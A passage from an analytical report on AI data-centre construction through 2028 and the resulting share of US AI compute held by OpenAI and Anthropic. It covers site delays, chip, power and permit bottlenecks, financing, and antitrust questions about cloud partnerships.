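The announced price of a single site can be misleading in the same way. OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a 3.2 GW site in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). That price probably leaves out the chips, because it comes to less than $10 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of working servers typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

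### How outsiders check progress

Analysts estimate how much power a data centre could use without overheating by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite pictures, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). They check this estimate against permits and company statements. Epoch AI now follows 86 sites, which hold about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

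Even when satellite pictures show that a building could run, they don't always show whether it is running. The research firm SynMax therefore flew drones with thermal cameras over Abilene and confirmed that the first two buildings were operating, according to its *Vulcan Weekly Research*.

SemiAnalysis also uses software to check thousands of local government and utility websites for permits and power agreements, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They treat a project as fairly safe once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. In New Jersey, a developer promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025. A mid-December satellite image showed workers still installing the second set of chillers, and only about 25 MW was running.

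Trackers disagree about how common such delays are. SynMax saw signs of possible delay at 40% of the sites it studied, including two of OpenAI's in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was on schedule. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that their forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites.

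Both findings can be true, because many sites open a few months after the date their developer announced, and a forecaster who expected a later date from the start would not need to revise the forecast. Both firms sell their tracking data, so each has a reason to promote its own method.

### Where the largest sites stand

OpenAI's Stargate project, with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has seven American sites. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put their planned capacity at over 9 GW. The table adds later observations from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). The news on Abilene comes from Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026).

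| Site | Planned compute (million H100e) | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.0 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September; the last two probably opened around 1 November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 4.2 | September: five of ten buildings roofed, cooling going in at three, no chips running |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 4.6 | June: structures going up, no finished roofs |
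| Milam County, Texas | 2.5 | March: first building framed and partly roofed |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2.6 | February: foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 2.9 | March: foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | February: some land cleared |

The seven sites would supply about 18 million H100e, half of what OpenAI would have at the end of 2028 if it met its own targets. Epoch AI expects the five large sites that follow Abilene to be finished in the last quarter of 2028. That schedule has no slack, but each site opens in stages, so a short delay would push only the last buildings into 2029.

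The New Mexico site is the most doubtful. Its developers planned two on-site gas power plants, each designed to stay just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one plant could emit 521 tons and the other 388. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas, and the state refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029.

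In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which protects Oracle contractually if the campus does not open in 2028 as planned. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*, Oracle says the notice does not by itself mean a delay, and the pipeline is now expected to open in February 2027. The campus could still open in 2028, but it has little room for another setback.

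Losing the whole New Mexico site would lower OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing power by only about one or two percentage points. If the two labs met their known plans, they would have 67 million H100e out of about 280 million worldwide, or 24%. Their share would fall to 22% if the New Mexico chips went to another company's data centre, or closer to 23% if nobody installed them.

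Outsiders can identify far less of Anthropic's future capacity. In Epoch AI's site-by-site forecasts, New Carlisle reaches 1.7 million H100e in March 2028, and three other sites that serve Anthropic reach a combined 1.6 million by late 2027. The four sites together have about a tenth of the 31 million H100e that 15 GW would supply in 2028. Some of the rest will be in ordinary cloud data centres, and some in buildings that nobody has linked to Anthropic yet.

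Competitors are building sites just as large. Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion that OpenAI turned down and should have 1.5 million H100e there by November 2027.

### Whose capacity a delay removes

Delays can raise or lower the labs' share, depending on whose capacity is delayed. In the forecast built from Patel's figures, the two labs have 34.8 of the world's 100 GW at the end of 2027 and take 42 of the 70 GW added in 2028. The next table removes a quarter of the 2028 additions, or 17.5 GW.

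| Who loses the 17.5 GW | Two labs (GW) | World (GW) | Labs' share in watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no delay) | 76.8 | 170 | 45% |
| Everyone in proportion | 66.3 | 152.5 | 43% |
| Only other companies | 76.8 | 152.5 | 50% |
| Only the two labs | 59.3 | 152.5 | 39% |

A delay that affects everyone equally lowers the labs' share of computing power by less than two percentage points. The share falls only because, in this forecast, the labs take a larger part of the new capacity than they hold of the old. If the delay affects only the labs or only everyone else, the share changes by five or six points.

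### Chips and memory

A shortage of chips may replace the shortage of buildings. SemiAnalysis suggested this in October, when it counted 60 GW of data centres under construction. Patel had expected it since at least February, when he argued that chip factories and memory makers had no spare capacity and that new plants take years to build, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive says that the company's supply chain can meet only about 70% of demand, though Nvidia has an incentive to tell customers that its chips are scarce.

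Memory is a large part of the problem. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 61,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) for the processors and 170,000 for the memory, according to notes by Kandek (2026). The fast memory in AI chips takes four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports Patel's estimate that memory will make up 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

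This shortage would probably not hurt the labs more than others. Nvidia has secured chips and memory for several years, and it supplies companies that rent to both labs. Anthropic can also run its models on chips from Google and Amazon. When chips are scarce but buildings are not, a late building hurts its tenant less, because the supplier can install the same chips elsewhere. If the labs can earn more from a chip than anyone else, scarcity should increase their share of the available chips.

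OpenAI's own chip may be an exception. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 GW of it in its 2027 financial year, but because the chip is new, it may have to wait behind established products for memory.

### Grid connections and turbines

Connecting to the electricity grid takes seven to ten years in several American cities. Many builders therefore generate their own power, usually from gas, and at least three Stargate sites will do so. But GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric, two of the main suppliers of electrical equipment, have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, and one small transformer part takes three to five years to arrive.

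Suppliers give places in the queue to customers who pay early. For on-site power systems, Knuhtsen and colleagues report deposits of 10 to 15%. This favours hyperscalers, which own spare land in many places and can afford to order equipment before choosing a site. If one county refuses a project, they can move it to another, whereas a lab that has signed for a particular campus has to wait for it.

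Power shortages therefore probably slow the labs somewhat more than the hyperscalers, especially at new campuses like the one in New Mexico. The labs can partly avoid these shortages by renting finished capacity from companies that build faster. SpaceX wants to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. But SpaceX decides whether to sell that capacity, and it has charged several times the normal price.

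### Permit freezes and local bans

Local bans have had little effect on data centres due in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW that year, and buildings for 22 GW of it are already under construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), more than 300 local bans are in force, and together with a pause in New York State they delay about 2.3 GW. Most bans stop only new applications, and many apply in places where nobody was planning to build.

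Texas is more important. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of planned data centres, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections of 75 MW or more. ERCOT also expects to miss its April 2027 deadline for studying the first group of projects, according to Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers*. In September, the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data centre permits.

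On 1 November SemiAnalysis judged that the 2027 build-out was "largely locked in" and the 2028 build-out "less secure", and named a long freeze in Texas as the biggest risk. The environmental regulator returned to normal two weeks later. The risk remains, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause from 19 January 2027, and ERCOT will not finish its audit until December at the earliest.

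Rystad Energy, a research firm, estimates in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that a new pause would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027, and more than 10 GW if it lasted another year. The firm finds that slow construction delays much more capacity, pushing nearly a third of what the firm expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

Rystad Energy is also less optimistic about 2028 than Patel. It expects the United States to add 121 GW from 2027 to 2030, including 49 GW in the last two years, which leaves 72 GW for 2027 and 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right that 38 GW will arrive in 2027, Rystad's forecast leaves only 34 GW for 2028, whereas Patel expects yearly additions worldwide to grow by 40%. This comparison is rough because Rystad and SemiAnalysis may count data centres differently, but it suggests that growth in 2028 is far from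 certain.

OpenAI is more exposed to the Texas freeze than most companies, because nearly half of the planned Stargate capacity is in the state. Its three Texas sites were all under construction before the freeze, and Shackelford has its own gas supply, so it does not have to wait for a grid connection. But on-site generators need air permits, so a long pause could still delay later phases. Competitors also have plans in Texas, and the first data-centre permit after the freeze apparently went to SpaceX.

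Rules on grid costs may last longer than any freeze. From January, Virginia will require new data centres to commit to 14 years of power and offer collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A 1 GW site could therefore need $1.5 billion of collateral, which Google or Amazon could provide more easily than a new developer working for a lab.

### Debt and guarantees

OpenAI and Anthropic would need 21 GW of new capacity to grow from about 10 GW at the end of 2026 to the 31 GW in their known plans for 2028. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $920 billion. Meeting the forecast built from Patel's figures would cost about $2.8 trillion over the same two years. The labs' landlords and lenders would provide most of this money and recover it through rent.

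Lenders have so far been willing to finance the labs' expansion. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. Anthropic has since raised far more from its share sale.

But much of that debt relied on guarantees from Anthropic's suppliers. In the first TPU deal, investors charged 5.75% interest on $24 billion that Broadcom guaranteed and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it did not. The difference slightly overstates the value of the guarantee, because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last. With the $63 billion deal in October, Broadcom could owe lenders up to about $72 billion if Anthropic defaulted. If growth on this scale continues, Broadcom will eventually have to decide how much of its own credit to risk on one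 customer.

Anthropic may pay part of its Broadcom rent in notes that carry 9% interest. If its revenue does not meet agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price, UA.News reports.

OpenAI depends on cloud providers that are themselves short of cash. Oracle expects to raise about $40 billion from debt and new shares to pay for its expansion. CoreWeave spent $5.7 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026. The largest technology companies are borrowing too. Six hyperscalers have about $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments and another $1.5 trillion of leases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Epoch AI expected that, starting in the third quarter, the five largest would spend more on equipment than their operations earn.

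If borrowing became harder for everyone, the labs would probably suffer more than Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Those three have large, profitable businesses, while each lab needs someone else to guarantee its payments or borrow on its behalf. Tighter credit would therefore probably lower the labs' share of computing power, even if it slowed the whole industry.

### Whether revenue covers the bills

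Anthropic's revenue is not yet enough to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, compared with annualized revenue of $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and the bills will rise gradually.

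Anthropic projects revenue of $190 to $200 billion for 2028. Its compute commitments of $117 billion a year would take about 60% of that, slightly more than the 55% it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans its commitments around a revenue scenario near the 10th percentile, so he expects revenue to be higher about nine times in ten. If he is right about the odds, Anthropic can pay for the capacity it has already ordered. It also has enough cash and credit, including the proceeds of its share sale, to cover nearly two years of these commitments.

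OpenAI has less room for a revenue shortfall, because it needs new money from investors even if its sales meet the forecast. It expects revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grows at a steady rate, it will total about $760 billion over the five years, almost $100 billion less than the compute bill. OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other costs, and it expects to use up $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030. Financial documents from before its spring funding round showed $121 billion of spending on research compute in 2028 alone.

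Weak revenue would lower the labs' share more directly than any problem with construction. If customers spent less than expected, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop adding capacity, and the companies that lease them chips would offer those chips to someone else. Google and Meta could keep using their chips for search, advertising and their own models, so they could wait much longer than the labs for demand to recover. But they would probably also order fewer new chips, which would limit the fall in the labs' share.

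## From a world share to a United States share

No forecaster appears to have published an estimate of how much American AI compute OpenAI and Anthropic will use at the end of 2028. Dean's forecast of 31% comes closest, but it is a share of the world's compute and only runs to the end of 2027. This report therefore calculates the American figures below by converting the world shares derived from Epoch AI's growth rates and Patel's forecast. In the three main scenarios, the two labs use 49 to 70% of the AI compute in the United States, though the top of that range is much less plausible than the bottom.

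### The formula

US share = world share × (fraction of the labs' compute in the US ÷ fraction of all AI compute in the US)

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and 70 of them are in the United States. The two labs use 40 units, and 85% of those, or 34, are in the United States. Their share of world compute is 40%, and their share of United States compute is 34 ÷ 70, or about 49%.

The labs' share of United States compute is higher than their share of world compute only because they keep a larger fraction of their compute in the country than other users do. If power shortages pushed everyone's new sites abroad at the same rate, both fractions would fall together and the labs' United States share would hardly change.

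### How much of the world's AI compute is in the United States

The usual estimate of the United States' share of the world's AI computing power is about 75%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted around 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in March 2025, and China around 15%. Epoch AI gives three-quarters for May 2025, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) use the same figure in *The Compute Coalition*. All three figures draw on the same collection of publicly reported clusters, so they are not independent measurements. Companies in some countries publicise their clusters less than American companies do, so the collection may overstate the United States' share. In the same data, China's share climbs to about 40% in early 2022, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that this rise may not have been real.

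Patel estimates that 70% of the watts deployed in 2026 are going to the United States, compared with 45–50% in 2022. The forecast built from his figures starts with 20 GW worldwide and adds 150 GW by the end of 2028, so the United States share of the initial 20 GW has little effect on the result. If that share is 75%, and 70% of the added capacity is in the United States, the country will have 120 of the world's 170 GW, or 71%. SemiAnalysis's separate forecasts of capacity added in 2027, 38 GW in the United States and 50 GW worldwide, imply a slightly higher share of 76% for that year.

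Europe 2031 instead estimates the shares other regions will have and assigns the rest to the United States. It forecasts that Europe will have 8% of the world's AI gigawatts in 2028. If China has 13% by then, halfway between its present share and the forecast for 2031, and the remaining countries have 10%, the United States will have 69%.

That figure is in watts. China's 11.5% of the world's gigawatts supplies only about 5% of its H100e, so a watt in China provides about 40% as much computing power as a watt elsewhere. If the world total is 100 units, China's 13 units count as about 5, which lowers the total to 92 and raises the American share to 75%. The adjustment is rough because the 5% figure counts chips that Chinese companies own, some of which are in other countries.

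The right fraction therefore depends on how the world share was calculated. Epoch AI counts in H100e, so 75% is the better match for its figures. The weights applied to Patel's gigawatts count every new watt equally, whether it is Chinese or American, so the right fraction for his scenarios is 70%.

The AI Futures Project assumes a much higher United States share, 87% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and 84% at the end of the decade, according to an earlier version of Europe 2031's forecast. With China at 11%, the 87% figure leaves about 2% for everyone else. Europe alone probably has more than that, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all its major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle. The 84% is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

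The location of the 2028 capacity is already largely settled. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, so most sites that open by the end of 2028 need approval by the end of 2026. Delays could still shift some later capacity abroad. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre $543 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The delay would also drop the United States from second to fifth place among the ten countries they compare, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

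### Why half is the wrong figure

The United States is often said to have about 50% of the world's data centre capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives that figure for all data centres, including those that host websites, store files and run company databases. Most of that equipment has no AI chips. The labs' compute consists of AI chips, so a total that includes ordinary servers is the wrong denominator for calculating their share.

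The error is large. If the labs hold 43% of world compute and 85% of their compute is in the United States, a denominator of 50% would give them 73% of American compute instead of 49%. If they hold 58% of world compute, the same denominator would give them 99%, leaving almost nothing for Google, Meta, Microsoft and everyone else.

Ordinary capacity is also growing far more slowly than AI compute, and in different places. Hyperscale data centre capacity of all kinds grew by 36% worldwide in a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), while AI compute grew 2.6 times. Dublin is among the eight largest hyperscale markets, but it has none of the largest known AI sites.

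Counting data centres is an even worse measure, because it gives a small server hall the same weight as Colossus 2, which now has almost 1.5 million H100e. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

### Where the labs' chips are

Neither lab publishes the location of its chips, so the 85% used here is a judgement. The known United States sites give a minimum share for each lab. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle and the Mississippi site held 56% of Anthropic's estimated compute, if Anthropic had the use of both. Abilene was running about 100,000 GB200 chips (0.25 million H100e), or 15% of OpenAI's estimated compute. Most of the rest was in ordinary cloud data centres, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have in many countries.

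The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI knows of, including New Carlisle and Abilene, are all American. This is weaker evidence of a high American share than it seems, because Epoch AI began by tracking 13 American sites and only later added sites abroad. Those 13 sites also held only about 15% of the world's AI compute, so a list of large data centres cannot show where most chips are.

The labs' future sites are more clearly in the United States. All seven Stargate sites, which would supply about half of the computing power OpenAI plans to have at the end of 2028, are there. Epoch AI now projects 5.1 million H100e for the New Mexico site alone. If that site had no capacity running by the end of 2028, the American share of the two labs' planned compute would fall by only about one percentage point. Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom is also mostly for capacity in the United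 States.

OpenAI's plans abroad have shrunk. It had intended to start with 230 MW at Narvik in Norway, but Microsoft will now rent more than 30,000 Nvidia chips there from the cloud company Nscale. Google is taking over the London capacity that OpenAI gave up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, that it would still use compute in Norway through Microsoft, "just as we already do in other parts of the world". Some of the capacity that OpenAI rents from Microsoft must therefore already be outside the United States, and no list of OpenAI's own projects would include it.

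The Gulf could take a larger share. The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5 GW project, and OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds in the region are also discussing joining a $20 to $30 billion financing round. If they invest, they may want some of the chips located in the Gulf.

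A lab does not need chips abroad just to serve foreign customers. OpenAI has about a billion users around the world, but sending an answer across an ocean takes a fraction of a second, usually much less time than computing it. Rules that keep a customer's data inside a country are a better reason to run models abroad. These rules probably matter most for customers who buy Claude through the large clouds, and serving them used about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Even if half of that ran abroad, it would be only about 5% of Anthropic's total.

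The labs' known plans add up to 31 GW at the end of 2028. If 85% of that is in the United States, 4.7 GW would be abroad, about twenty times the first phase at Narvik. Nobody has identified that much foreign capacity for the labs, so the United States share may well be above 85%. But rented cloud capacity is hard to trace, so a range of 75 to 95% seems fair.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

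The first scenario uses Epoch AI's growth rates. The other two use Patel's additions and differ only in how much of the 2028 capacity goes to the labs. All three assume that 85% of the labs' compute is in the United States, and the last column shows the results for shares from 75% to 95%.

| Scenario | Two labs' world share | All AI compute in the US | Two labs' US share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
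| Labs grow fourfold a year, world threefold | 43% | 75% | 49% | 43–54% |
| Patel's additions, labs take half in 2028 | 45% | 70% | 55% | 48–61% |
| Patel's additions, labs take three-quarters in 2028 | 58% | 70% | 70% | 62–79% |

Assuming that 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, the same method puts the two labs' share of American AI compute at about 21% at the end of 2025. To reach half by the end of 2028, they would need 41 to 44% of the world's compute. A majority of American compute is therefore easier to reach than a majority of the world's, and the first two scenarios put the labs close to half of American compute.

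The third scenario is hard to reconcile with what other companies want. If the United States has 85% of the labs' new capacity and 70% of the world's, taking three-quarters of the world's additions means taking 0.75 × 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or 91%, of the new American compute in 2028. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX would have to rent out nearly everything they built in the country that year. In the second scenario, the labs take 61% of the new American compute, leaving much more for their competitors.

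If the labs took that much of the supply, they would probably have to use more foreign capacity, because little would be left in the United States. Keeping the 85% fixed therefore overstates the American share in the third scenario. If the figure is 75% instead, the labs' share is 62%, and they take 80% of the new American compute.

The labs' known plans give a much lower figure than any of these. They amount to 24% of the world's compute, which converts to 27% of America's.

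### Adding Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind used about 10% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If its compute grows as fast as the world's total, it will still have about 10% in 2028. Google has data centres in many countries, so the simplest assumption is that the fraction of DeepMind's chips located in the United States is the same as for the world's AI chips overall. DeepMind's share of United States compute would then equal its share of world compute.

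Adding DeepMind raises the three results from 49, 55 and 70% to 59, 65 and 80%. The estimate for DeepMind is uncertain, and it could add 6 to 16 percentage points across Epoch AI's 90% interval.

Counting all of Google's chips, rather than only its lab's, would add much more. Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but the total already includes the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI rent from it. If those are a fifth of Google's chips, the other four-fifths add 20 points and raise the first two scenarios to 69% and 75%, which is another 10 points higher than when counting only the lab.

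That switch cannot work in the third scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic would take 75% of the world's new compute and Google 20%, which leaves 5% for everyone else. Patel expects Chinese factories alone to supply 5 to 10 GW of chips in 2028, or 7 to 14% of the total.

Counting the whole company also measures a different quantity, the compute Google could redirect to DeepMind if it gave up other business.

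### American soil and American owners

All these figures describe compute inside the United States, whoever owns it. One could instead count compute that American companies own anywhere in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. In Narvik, Norway, for example, a British company will own the chips, Microsoft will rent them, and OpenAI expects to use some of them.

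The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and SpaceX owned about 3%. American companies therefore owned at least 74%, and at most about 95%, because Chinese companies owned just over 5% by Epoch AI's estimate. If those proportions last until 2028 and American companies own 95% of the compute the two labs use, the labs would use between 43% and 55% of American-owned compute in the first scenario.

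That range includes the 49% for American soil, so the choice between the two definitions probably makes little difference for now. The two shares could diverge if American companies build heavily in the Gulf or Europe. A chip that Microsoft bought for Norway, for example, would count as American by ownership and foreign by location. The distinction already matters to governments, which can regulate data centers on their own territory much more directly than those abroad.

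### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the first scenario's 49% and changes one thing at a time. The second and third rows change what the share counts, and the others change assumptions about uncertain facts.

| What changes | Values tried | Resulting US share |
|---|---|---|
| The two labs' world share | 24% (known plans) to 58% (Patel, three-quarters) | 27–66% |
| Google | Add DeepMind, or all of Google's chips | 59–69% |
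| American owners instead of American soil | American companies own 74 to 95% of all AI compute | 43–55% |
| Labs' compute in the US | 75 to 95% | 43–54% |
| All AI compute in the US | 84% down to 70% | 44–52% |

The world share affects the result more than three times as much as either location figure, so better data on where the chips are would narrow the range only a little. Whether the labs can keep quadrupling their compute matters far more, and recent evidence suggests slower growth for Anthropic. The company expects to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. With chips improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, doubling the gigawatts multiplies computing power by about 2.7. If Anthropic doubled its gigawatts again in 2028, it would have about 14 GW. Together with the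 16 GW implied by OpenAI's targets, that almost exactly matches the known-plans case, in which the two labs use about 27% of American AI compute.

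## What it means for competition

If OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of American AI compute at the end of 2028, other developers will have to share the rest with search engines, social networks and every other user of AI chips. Some researchers think such a lead would help the two labs pull further ahead and shut out rivals. Others point out that labs with a small fraction of the leaders' chips are only a little behind them, and that customers still have many models to choose from. The two sides disagree mainly about whether more compute gives a lab a lasting lead.

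### How a lead in compute could shut out rivals

A lab pays to train a model once, no matter how many customers use it. If two labs each spend $10 billion on a model, and one has 50 million customers while the other has 5 million, the first must recover $200 from each customer and the second $2,000. The larger lab can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for the next generation of infrastructure.

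When chips are scarce, a small developer may be unable to get them at any reasonable price. The best evidence comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. One large cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another internal document, "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" whose steep discounts encouraged hoarding. Some developers waited months to rent AI chips.

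These documents are now two or three years old, and the FTC's staff did not know whether access had improved since. Rents have risen in the meantime. A startup that rents 10 megawatts at $13 million per megawatt pays $130 million a year. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay at least $25 million per megawatt to take most of the new compute in 2028. At that price, the startup would pay $250 million a year for the same chips. A leading lab could recover the increase from its customers, but a startup with an ordinary model probably could not.

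Weaker competition could reduce innovation as well as raise prices. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the AI market is becoming less competitive and will produce fewer inventions as a result. Large companies tend to improve what they already sell, and they may hold back a product that would undermine it. For example, AT&T's laboratory invented the answering machine, but the company kept it off the market while it had a telephone monopoly. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

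The comparison with AT&T is loose, because no AI lab has a monopoly and the incumbents that worry Corrigan most are Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which OpenAI and Anthropic began by challenging. If the two labs take a larger share of compute, they could weaken those incumbents. But Corrigan counts both labs among six American companies that have spent years building ever larger language models, and he fears that an industry with a single approach will miss better ones.

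### Clouds that invest in the labs they supply

The two labs can challenge the large technology companies only if those companies leave them free to compete. A study by the FTC's staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents up to September 2024 obtained through the agency's legal powers. According to public reports, by the time the study appeared Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

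Each lab promised to spend much of the money on its investor's cloud, an arrangement the staff called circular spending. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. Other cloud companies cannot compete for spending a lab has already promised its investor, and independent labs have to find their money elsewhere. Some of the labs' discounts were also much larger than those cloud companies advertised, but the staff could not say how they compared with the discounts other large customers negotiated.

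The documents also suggest that the partnerships affected what the cloud companies built themselves. One company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough to compete, an approach that adds a competitor. Elsewhere in the study, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice when they had already invested in a lab, which removes a competitor. At least one investor could see its lab's customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One contract in effect stopped a lab from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

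Some of these restrictions have since weakened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both rent from many companies. Anthropic's minimum payments still tie it to the largest of them.

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, finds meaningful concentration in AI infrastructure and models, and thinks circular financing may increase it. These financing loops are hard to judge from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. They note that some loops are normal in a healthy industry while others inflate valuations or restrict competition, and that public documents leave out private deals.

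### What American agencies have done since

American antitrust agencies have since paid more attention to Microsoft, and to cooperation among labs, than to the labs' share of compute. The 2025 study did not find that anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the study's publication but told readers to skip the section on possible harms to competition, or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC days later, thought three partnerships were too few to support broad conclusions. He also wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies.

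Under Ferguson, the FTC has continued an investigation of Microsoft it opened in late 2024. About a third of its early questions were about AI, including whether the investment in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop competing projects, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. In February 2026 the agency demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Sophia's *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*. The investigation focuses on software licences and product bundling, so even a successful case might not change who gets AI chips.

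The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that monitors AI safety (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). This inquiry concerns dangers to consumers, not the labs' partnerships with cloud companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Cooperation among the labs became an antitrust question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown for safety's sake and asked the government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss one. Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver, and several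 antitrust experts said existing law already allowed such talks. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging", Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said in April that his staff discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

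When fewer labs control the computing power, agreements to slow AI development become easier to reach and more effective. If two labs used half of American compute, a pact between them could slow frontier AI development even if no one else joined. That might help safety but harm customers, and antitrust law has no simple way to weigh one against the other.

### Why two large rivals may be enough

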